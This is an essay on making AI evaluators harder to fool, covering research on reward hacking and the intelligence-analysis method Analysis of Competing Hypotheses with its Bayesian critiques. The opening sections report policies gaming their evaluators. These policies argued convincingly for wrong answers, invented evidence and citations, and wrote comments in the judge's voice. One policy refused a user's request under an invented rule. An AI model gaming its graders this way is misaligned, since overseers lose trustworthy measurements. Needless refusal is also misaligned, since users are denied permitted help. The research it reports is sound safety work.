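# Structured alternative-hypothesis methods for making AI evaluators harder to fool

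## AI evaluators, and how training can teach a model to persuade them

Developers of language models now use other AI systems, called evaluators, to do much of the grading when they test and train a model. An evaluator often has no answer key, so it has to judge from the answer and the explanation that comes with it, and it can accept a wrong answer if the explanation is convincing. Structured alternative-hypothesis methods require the judge to list rival explanations and test the evidence against each one before deciding. Intelligence agencies adopted these methods for human analysts, and AI researchers have since tried related ideas on evaluators.

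*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) contains a typical case, in which training improved a model's explanation without correcting its answer. The model had to state whether the Belphins, who are robots in a short story, were robots or an alien race. Before a round of training, it answered "an alien race" and supported this with a quotation about how happy everybody was. The human evaluators noticed that the quotation had no bearing on the question. After the training, the model gave the same answer but argued that the Belphins come from another solar system, breathe a different air and have a different physiology, and it quoted a passage about the stars. The evaluators had the story in front of them but accepted the answer because, in their words, the argument "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

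AI evaluators make this mistake too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an evaluator changing its verdict on a wrong answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" when an explanation was added.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do next. A language model is such a rule because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The evaluator that scores the policy's answers can be an AI judge, which is a language model with a written instruction such as "mark this answer from 0 to 9", or a reward model, which developers train specifically to produce scores.

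Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out the usual recipe for a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model $R$ gives each answer a number, and training adjusts $R$ to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so if people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns the same preference.

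With an evaluator in place, training runs as a loop:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The evaluator scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.
4. The loop starts again with new prompts, for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses scores derived from human preferences, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses scores from an AI system.

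An invented example shows what the third step does. GRPO, a common algorithm, weights each answer by $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard question and all eight are wrong. The evaluator correctly rejects six (score 0) but accepts two (score 1) because they cite a page number. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two accepted answers get a weight of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. This shifts the policy towards citing page numbers. If the evaluator had rejected all eight, every score would have equalled the mean and the policy would not have changed, so all it can learn from this question comes from the evaluator's mistakes.

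On easier questions some answers are right, and the loop makes those more probable as well. Both kinds of learning happen together, and which one dominates depends on whether the policy can more easily become correct or convincing. On hard questions, becoming convincing is often easier. A policy is reward hacking when it gets higher scores by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better, which requires no intention to deceive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives invented references as a clear example. An answer that only looks sourced gets the same score as one with real sources until someone checks the references, which takes the most work.

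### The demonstration with human evaluators

People could easily spot much of the earlier reward hacking. For example, one summarising model scored well on an automatic measure but wrote summaries that people could barely read. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training could also produce wrong outputs that people would mistake for correct ones. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could check people's verdicts.

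One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The policy had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a "task-specific" reward model, built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and once with a "general" one, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the replies of two models. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. These tests stood in for human checking, since people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

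Human evaluators then judged the outputs. Thirty-five freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

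| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first row means that the evaluators' wrong-answer rejection rate (the share of incorrect answers they reject) fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. People approved the trained policy's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while its correctness barely changed. The evaluators hadn't become lazy, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

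The evaluators' comments suggest that the policy had learned to stop contradicting itself halfway through an argument and to invent relevant evidence. Its wrong programs were also more tangled, so people tended to test the code rather than read it, and the programs passed the tests that people thought of. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. When Wen and colleagues trained other policies on correctness itself, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

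The result is less general than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models had scored arguments about a story without ever receiving the story. The policy had received only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy mostly couldn't know the answer, the reward model couldn't check it, and training could improve little except the argument. Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell.

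The critics reran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts inputs short, and say they withheld the story on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

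This exchange doesn't undermine the human measurements. People did accept those wrong answers, and they accepted more of them after training. But the experiment gives little support to the claim that standard, well-built RLHF produces this by default. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that training pushes a model towards persuasion when the evaluator can't check the answer. That finding is still uncomfortable, because developers most want AI evaluators for tasks where checking is hard.

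### What later work has added

Missing information makes reward hacking easier, but training can produce it even when the evaluator has everything it needs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from competition-style mathematics. The AI judge saw the whole question and the whole written solution, and could solve about two thirds of such problems itself. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement. With only a policy and a judge in the training loop, the policy improved at mathematics for a while. Then its accuracy declined while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The policy had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and write comments in the judge's voice. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

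A better judge does not reliably fix this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the hacking. Judges that reason at length before scoring seemed to do much better, because the policies trained with them were also rated highly by a stronger judge that gave no scores during their training. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found a policy that refused the user's request, cited an invented rule against it and added a note praising the refusal. The same policy did very well on a public benchmark that used yet another judge.

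Some evaluator errors affect a policy's answers only to the questions it was trained on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models on short factual questions in 814 runs. When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the policy memorised it for that question, and almost nothing carried over to new ones. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions, in all eight runs. Yue and Vance tested length and not persuasiveness, but both are matters of an answer's form, so a persuasive style probably carries over too.

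Training a model to persuade may also weaken its own ability to notice falsehoods. In the experiments in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the models' fabrications became easier to spot as training went on, but the models became worse at recognising them.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were reliably more persuasive to people than expert humans, including championship debaters and professional canvassers.

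### Premature closure, and what intelligence agencies did about it

The people who accepted the Belphin argument showed what psychologists call premature closure and confirmation bias. Premature closure is settling on one explanation before properly considering the others. Confirmation bias is seeking or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. The two reinforce each other. A reader who has settled on "alien race" takes the distant solar system as support without asking whether robots could come from there too. They could, so the detail hardly helps to decide between the two explanations.

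Intelligence analysts work under similar conditions. They have little time and only fragments of evidence, some of which opponents may have planted. Techniques to keep analysts from settling on a conclusion too early circulated in the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) well before 2001, but analysts did not have to use them. Two failures changed that. The commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks reported in 2004 that agencies had information about parts of the plot but had not connected it, and that they had not seriously analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. It called this a failure of imagination.

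The other failure concerned Iraq. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had presumed the weapons existed and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. For example, CIA analysts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying were parts for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely casings for ordinary artillery rockets. The specialists were right, but their explanation was not fairly considered.

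Congress responded in December 2004 with a law that made the new Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out "alternative analysis". Structured analytic techniques became part of official training and standards. These are written procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit so that others can check it. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst uses a table to compare each item of evidence against several rival hypotheses. The agencies adopted these techniques because they seemed to fit the diagnosis, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

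### Better separation or more suspicion

Analysts missed a real threat before September 11 and saw one in Iraq that wasn't real. Agencies that had simply become readier to warn of threats would have done better on September 11 but no better, or worse, on Iraq.

An AI evaluator that is made to weigh rival explanations may accept fewer wrong outputs for two different reasons. It may have become better at separating right outputs from wrong ones, an ability called discriminability, so that it rejects more of the wrong ones and no more of the right ones. Or it may just reject more of everything, in which case only its decision criterion, or how readily it accepts any answer, has changed. The wrong-answer rejection rate alone is not enough to tell these apart, because a useless evaluator that rejects every output would get a perfect score. A study also has to report the right-answer rejection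 rate, which is the share of correct answers that the evaluator wrongly rejects.

Making a judge more suspicious can also harm the policy trained on its verdicts. In one set-up, Yue and Vance let the policy either answer or say "I don't know", and made an AI judge so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The judge put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96 but rejected the answer because the threshold was now 0.98. It rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, on questions it had not seen before, the policy said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known. When the researchers blocked those words, it got 94% of those capitals right.

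## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Richards Heuer, a specialist in analytic methods at the CIA, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in the 1970s. He set out its eight steps in a chapter of the same name in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). He wanted to prevent premature closure, especially what decision researchers call satisficing, or accepting the first explanation that seems to fit the evidence. Heuer's work is still widely influential, according to *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), published in the CIA's journal.

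### The eight steps on a small case

In August 2020, armed men reportedly hijacked the chemical tanker *Aegean II* off Somalia. The ship had slowed with an apparent mechanical problem and then suddenly changed direction. Some reports blamed pirates, and others a local militia that acts as the police. Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, built a small ACH table from the news coverage, with these two explanations and three items of evidence. The version below keeps Robinson's ratings, converted to numbers, and adds a third explanation and two more items with invented ratings.

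Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. Heuer recommends that a group of people with different backgrounds collect every possibility before judging any. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and if the right one is missing, the later steps can't find it. More than about seven hypotheses become unmanageable. For the tanker, the hypotheses might be that pirates hijacked it, that local police or militia seized it, or that police boarded a broken-down ship just to inspect it.

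Analysts should not reject a hypothesis at this stage merely because nothing supports it. In 1998 US agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and then India tested them. If India was hiding its preparations, the agencies should have expected to see no sign of them, so the lack of signs was hardly evidence against a test.

In step 2, the analyst lists the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything conspicuously missing. For each hypothesis, they ask what they should expect to see if it were true. Pirates would probably demand a ransom, so it matters whether anyone has received a demand.

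In step 3 the analyst puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Heuer left the notation open and mostly used pluses and minuses. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the five-point scale that analysts now learn: 2 for highly consistent, 1 for consistent, 0 for neutral or not applicable, −1 for inconsistent and −2 for highly inconsistent. The analyst works along the rows, comparing one item at a time with every hypothesis, whereas the usual practice is to take one favoured hypothesis and go through all the evidence for it.

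| Evidence | Pirates hijacked the ship | Police or militia seized it | Police boarded to inspect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The men wore police uniforms (likely) | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Somali waters have a history of piracy (certain) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Local media report a seizure by police or militia (likely) | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| The ship had a mechanical problem | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The men were armed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
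| **Inconsistency score** | **−4** | **−1** | **−2** |

Step 4 is to delete evidence that doesn't discriminate between the hypotheses. Pirates, militiamen and police inspectors would all carry weapons, so the last item of evidence can go onto a separate list in case someone asks about it later. The remaining evidence should be diagnostic, meaning much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares non-diagnostic evidence to a fever, which is a sign that a patient is ill but not much help in identifying the illness. This is also the time to reword the hypotheses, or to merge two that no evidence could separate.

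In step 5, the analyst adds up the negative ratings in each column to get that hypothesis's inconsistency score, then ranks the hypotheses, starting with the score closest to zero. Here the seizure ranks first with −1, followed by the inspection with −2 and the pirates with −4.

Step 6 tests how much this ranking depends on a few items. Without the media report, the pirates score −2, and the seizure and the inspection tie at −1. If the uniforms are also removed, the pirates score 0 and come first. The verdict therefore rests on two items, both of which Robinson marked as only "likely". The analyst can then recheck the sources for those items and consider whether someone might have planted them.

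Step 7 is to report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, with the reasons for rejecting the weaker ones. Heuer notes that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance, which leaves a lot of room for the alternatives. For the tanker, the analyst would rank a seizure first and an inspection a close second, and would warn that piracy becomes the leading explanation if the uniforms and the media report both turn out to be false.

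Step 8 is to name in advance what would change the verdict. A ransom demand would point to pirates, charges against the captain would point to a seizure, and the arrival of a repair crew would point to an inspection. Naming these beforehand makes them harder to explain away if they happen.

The *Aegean II* was free again after five days. The European Union's counter-piracy force cited a port authority's account that nobody had hijacked the ship and that police had boarded it for an inspection while it drifted, waiting for technical help. The table ranks that explanation only second, and has a column for it only because of hindsight. Robinson's demonstration had no such column, and more careful rating of the evidence could not have made up for the omission.

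### Why only the negative ratings count

The mechanical problem fits the inspection better than anything else in the table, but its rating of 2 adds nothing to the score because the method deliberately ignores positive ratings. Heuer argues that it is easy to compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, so a long list is weak support. Evidence that clearly contradicts a reasonable hypothesis is hard to find, and a single item may be enough to reject the hypothesis. Ignoring positive ratings is also a blunt way to correct for confirmation bias.

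Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. His point was about universal statements such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Intelligence questions are mostly about particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single item of evidence rarely settles them. For example, the men's police uniforms count against piracy but don't rule it out, because pirates can get hold of uniforms.

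Heuer called the ranking by minuses rough, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a single symbol can't express degrees of inconsistency. The five-point scale partly addresses the second problem by allowing two degrees. But it also makes the result look more like a measurement, so readers are likely to trust totals of −4 and −1 more than a handful of minus signs.

### The same ratings under Bayes' rule

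Probability theory has its own rule for weighing rival hypotheses, and it uses evidence in both directions. For two hypotheses A and B and an item of evidence e, Bayes' rule is:

$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}$$

The term on the left is the posterior odds, which is how many times more probable A is than B after considering the evidence. The prior odds are the same comparison before the evidence. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Evidence is diagnostic when this ratio is far from 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence does not change the odds.

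*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) illustrates the rule with a medical example. One person in 100 has a certain disease. A test is positive for 99% of the people who have it and for 2% of those who don't. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, so after a positive test the odds are 1 to 2, which is a one-in-three chance that the patient is ill. That is far lower than most people would guess from such an accurate test.

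ACH and Bayes' rule can favor different hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A's inconsistency score is −2 and B's is −1, so an analyst who follows ACH ranks B first, even though almost nothing supports B and four of the five items strongly fit A.

To apply Bayes' rule, each rating needs a probability. Suppose that a rating of 2 means the evidence had a 0.9 probability if the hypothesis is true, and that 1 means 0.7, 0 means 0.5, −1 means 0.3 and −2 means 0.1. These values are only illustrative. If the items are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply:

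$$A: \; 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.066$$

$$B: \; 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.026$$

The first four items multiply the odds in A's favour by about 7.5, and the fifth, which is the only one ACH uses, divides them by 3. With equal priors, A is now about 2.5 times as probable as B.

The result depends on what probability a −2 represents. If "highly inconsistent" meant a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, A's product would fall to about 0.0066 and B would lead by 4 to 1. The two methods agree only when that probability is below 0.04. ACH therefore works well when the worst rating means the evidence nearly refutes a hypothesis, which is the situation Heuer had in mind, but works badly when it only means "rather surprising".

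More generally, the inconsistency score would rank hypotheses as Bayes' rule does if four things were true:

- All the hypotheses were equally probable at the start.
- The items of evidence were independent of one another.
- The ratings 0, 1 and 2 all stood for the same probability.
- A −1 divided that probability by some fixed number, and a −2 divided it by the same number twice.

The third condition is the strangest, because it makes three of the five points on the scale mean the same thing.

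Deleting evidence in step 4 can also lose information, because evidence consistent with several hypotheses can still favor one of them. An item with a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under another has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ten independent items like that would shift the odds by a factor of about 58. Yet official US guidance, which Mandel and colleagues quote, classes evidence that could support more than one hypothesis as unimportant for choosing between them.

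### What "consistent" means, and other gaps

The table is made up of ratings of consistency, but Mandel and colleagues point out that ACH never clearly defines the word. It could mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two resemble each other. These can be very different, as in an example that Pope and Jøsang borrow from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer of the MITRE Corporation. An analyst learns that sensors have detected krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and concludes that the country probably has a uranium enrichment programme, because krypton is what one would expect from such a programme. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks.

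To see the size of the mistake, suppose that the chance of detecting krypton is 0.9 with an enrichment programme and 0.6 without one, and that one in ten such countries has a programme. After the detection, the probability of a programme is only 1 in 7. The detection is "highly consistent" with enrichment because it is likely if a programme exists, but it is poor evidence that one does.

In his chapter, Heuer rightly tells analysts to consider what they should expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and he suggests that they may write this as a probability in each cell instead of a plus or minus. Problems start when analysts reduce the question to a rating of "consistency" and have to remember what the rating stands for.

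An example in *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) shows how easily this goes wrong. The invented case concerns possible terrorist attacks on oil facilities around the Iranian city of Abadan, and one of its five hypotheses is that no attack will happen. The daily output of the Abadan refinery, one of seven items of evidence, received a minus under "no attack", even though the refinery produces the same amount of oil whether or not anyone plans to bomb it. "No attack" received a minus for all seven items and would come last in the ranking.

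That example also shows the problem with ignoring base rates, which are how often events happen before considering any specific evidence. Attacks on refineries are rare, so "no attack" should start out as much more likely, but an ACH table has no place for this. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a forum post that is otherwise enthusiastic about Heuer's method, has to enter the prior as if it were an item of evidence. In the tanker table, that item is the history of piracy. It got a −1 against the police explanations, but that score isn't based on how often pirates actually took ships, and there had been no piracy incident there for three years.

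Correlated evidence causes a different error. The local media may have reported a police seizure because somebody told them about the uniforms. In that case the uniforms and the media report are largely one piece of evidence, but the table still gives the pirate hypothesis −2 for each. If each item had a likelihood ratio of 4 against piracy, two independent items would give 16 to 1, but if the second only repeated the first, they would give 4 to 1. Using Bayes' rule instead of the table doesn't fix this by itself, because treating the items as independent gives the wrong answer there too.

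### Formal repairs

Researchers have built several versions of ACH that keep the list of hypotheses and the list of evidence but replace the arithmetic.

Pope and Jøsang replaced steps 3 to 6. In their version, the analyst gives a base rate for each hypothesis, then judges each item of evidence as if it were true and again as if it were false. Considering both cases matters because the absence of something can be more diagnostic than its presence. For example, a fever does little to identify a patient's illness, but the lack of one may rule out several. Software then calculates how diagnostic each item is on a scale from 0 to 1, so the analyst no longer has to guess.

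The questions in this version depend on how the evidence relates to the hypothesis. Krypton is a by-product, so the analyst asks how likely the gas would be with and without an enrichment programme. Other evidence helps cause or prevent an outcome. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would treat Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba as a grave threat. He probably meant to deter the Soviets from sending them, so the better question is how likely the missiles are, given the warning. An analyst who instead asks how likely such a warning would be if missiles were on their way might take it as a sign that they were.

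Pope and Jøsang combine the judgements using subjective logic, a calculus that separates doubt from disbelief. An opinion consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that add up to 1, together with a base rate a. Its expected probability is b + a·u, so b = 0.7, d = 0.1, u = 0.2 and a = 0.5 give 0.8. An analyst who knows almost nothing can express that with a large u instead of giving a falsely precise estimate. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* makes the same criticism, that ACH represents uncertainty too coarsely, and uses a related calculus of belief functions.

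This only partly solves the problem of missing base rates. For events that can happen only once, Pope and Jøsang strongly discourage unequal base rates, and they want any reason for favouring one hypothesis entered openly as evidence so that nobody counts it twice. This keeps hidden prejudice out, but equal base rates also make each hypothesis's starting probability depend on how many hypotheses the analyst lists. Piracy starts at one half in a table with two columns and at one third in a table with three, although the facts about Somalia are the same. The step that combines the items of evidence still treats them as independent.

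Valtorta and colleagues deal with correlated evidence more directly by turning the table into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect hypotheses to the evidence they would produce and each arrow carries probabilities. In their oil example, one item has a probability of 0.7 if terrorists plan to bomb the pipeline and 0.01 if they don't, which is a likelihood ratio of 70. The analyst must also supply prior probabilities. A direct translation of an ACH table has only two layers, hypotheses and evidence, and can't show that one item of evidence depends on another. Valtorta and colleagues therefore add nodes in between. For the tanker, an arrow from the uniforms to the media report would stop the report from counting as fresh evidence. They consider this especially important for rumours and deception. Karvetski, Olson, Gantz and Cross, whom Mandel and colleagues cite among the critics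 of ACH, also took up Bayesian networks in 2013.

Robinson, who works at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, used an argument graph instead. Each item of evidence is an argument that attacks any hypothesis it is inconsistent with, and the hypotheses attack each other because only one can be true. A hypothesis survives if every argument that attacks it is itself defeated. When Robinson treated all the evidence in his two-column table as certain, neither hypothesis survived, because each was inconsistent with at least one item.

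With uncertainty the result is more informative. Robinson gave the uniforms and the media report a probability of 0.65 each and let the history of piracy defeat the police explanation half the time. Piracy then survives only if the uniforms and the media report are both false and the history of piracy counts against the police:

$$0.35 \times 0.35 \times 0.5 \approx 0.06$$

The police explanation survives with a probability of about 0.44, and the graph is inconclusive in roughly the other half of cases. Robinson used the graph mainly to decide what to investigate next. By his measure, which quantifies step 8, new evidence against the police explanation would change the result about four times as much as new evidence against the media report.

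The graph still ignores support, since a positive rating creates no attack. Robinson also assumed that the items of evidence were independent, which he admits may be false in a real analysis. He picked the probabilities arbitrarily for the demonstration. Every repair needs numbers that an analyst may have no good way to estimate. Valtorta and colleagues had not yet tried their networks on working analysts' problems.

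### The table as an aid to thought

Heuer intended the table to aid the analyst's judgement, and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Much of the criticism treats it as a calculator instead. In Heuer's view, the table makes sure that an analyst considers every combination of evidence and hypothesis and notices which few items drive the judgement. It also leaves a record that others can check. A colleague who thinks that police uniforms are easy to buy in Somalia can dispute the −2 in the pirates' column instead of arguing about the conclusion in general.

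Comparing hypotheses may help even if the arithmetic is poor. According to *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Heuer found that asking analysts for their assumptions did little good, because they believed their conclusions followed directly from the data. They began to notice their assumptions when they had to compare those conclusions with other possibilities. Bayes' rule also supports making the comparison, since evidence can only favour a hypothesis over some alternative.

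If the analyst disagrees with the finished table, Heuer takes this as a sign that some factor is missing and tells the analyst to add it. That is sensible when the factor is real, but it weakens this defence, because an analyst who is set on a conclusion can keep adding rows until the table supports it. The record will then give the false impression that the analyst compared the hypotheses carefully.

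Heuer claimed that the procedure increases the odds of getting the right answer, as well as leaving a tidy record. The US government's 2009 handbook of analytic techniques went further and described the method as highly effective when there is a lot of data to evaluate. Mandel and colleagues note that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

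## What experiments found when people used the method

Agencies taught ACH for years before anyone tested it on more than a few dozen people. A 2024 review found seven articles reporting experiments on six groups of participants, according to a reader's notes on Hypothes.is (2024). None of the articles showed that ACH improves analysis overall. David Mandel, a scientist at Canada's defence research agency, worked on four of the seven articles and on the review, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers who are critical of the method.

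Some experiments tested whether ACH makes people less biased, others tested whether it makes their conclusions more accurate, and a few examined whether the record it leaves is complete and matches the conclusion. People can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. For example, someone who weighs every piece of evidence fairly may still combine the evidence badly, and a complete record can support a wrong conclusion.

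### Less bias

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues directly tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. They republished the experiment in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, and later articles usually cite it under his name.

Twenty-four employees of a large research corporation investigated the explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa* in April 1989. They considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the bags of gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others. The evidence came in four rounds of 15 items, and after each round the participants divided 100 points among the explanations. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and gun captain explanations, but the later rounds contained more evidence against both, and by the researchers' own ratings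 friction was the best explanation in the end. Half the participants had taken a short tutorial in ACH and filled in a table as they read, while the other half just read and rated the evidence at the end.

Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. To measure bias, the researchers correlated people's confidence in an explanation after one round with how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. The bias was in how much weight they gave the evidence. For example, they might give a 2 to evidence for their favourite explanation and a 1 to equally good evidence for another.

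The results looked different when the researchers separated the participants by experience:

| | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never worked as an intelligence analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Had worked as an intelligence analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

The first row is the main evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias in novices, and it compares seven people with five. The researchers had not planned this comparison, which was possible only because half of the volunteers happened to have worked as analysts. Their significance test also treated each person's nine observations as if they came from nine different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The difference in the second row is not statistically significant.

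ACH did not clearly help people to abandon a first impression either. Average confidence in friction rose by about 9 points with ACH and fell by about 2 without it, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be chance, and ramming was still the leading explanation in both groups. ACH had a clearer effect on how people misread evidence that the researchers considered neutral. ACH users misread it no less often, but their mistakes were split more evenly between favouring an explanation and counting against it (53 of 101 favoured one, compared with 61 of 78 without ACH).

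Later tests with more people found no reduction in bias. Whitesmith (2019) tested seven members of the UK intelligence community and 39 staff and students at King's College London, using a scenario she adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects in Whitesmith's experiment. In serial-position effects, information counts for more just because it came first or last.

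Maegherman and colleagues (2020) asked 191 law students to investigate a criminal suspect. One group learned ACH and the other received general information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than could incriminate him, and both became less convinced of his guilt. The students therefore showed little bias for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of those who had learned ACH said they had used the table.

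It is also unclear how biased analysts are to begin with. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which US Army intelligence analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. The analysts received equal amounts of new evidence for the two most likely routes, yet tended to become more confident in the route they had first chosen. In a more recent experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets chose between two hypotheses using finished tables, which were designed so that people's choices would show which ratings they used. About 66% weighed supporting and contradicting evidence together, 19% used only the supporting evidence, and 15% used only the contradicting evidence, as ACH requires.

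These two results are compatible because the American analysts had already committed to an answer when the new evidence arrived, while the Dutch analysts saw everything at once and had no earlier answer to defend. The Dutch results are therefore weak evidence about premature closure, but they give another reason to doubt the rule of ignoring supporting evidence. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 40 of the 41 people who weighed both supporting and contradicting evidence changed their answer accordingly, but only three of the nine who relied on contradicting evidence did so.

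### Accuracy

According to Cheikes and colleagues, an early experiment by Folker (2000) found that ACH helped intelligence analysts identify the correct answer to one problem but not to another. Both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence.

Mandel and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 UK analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience in the job. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also knew how common each of twelve features was in each tribe, and which of them the prisoner had. For example, 90% of the Acanda practised a religion and he did not. The story included a truth serum, so the analysts could trust all his answers.

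The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to learn ACH and then apply its eight steps to this problem. The control group got two blank pages and a short instruction to consider how likely each tribe was, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. This made the trial a tougher test of ACH than a comparison with analysts who had no guidance.

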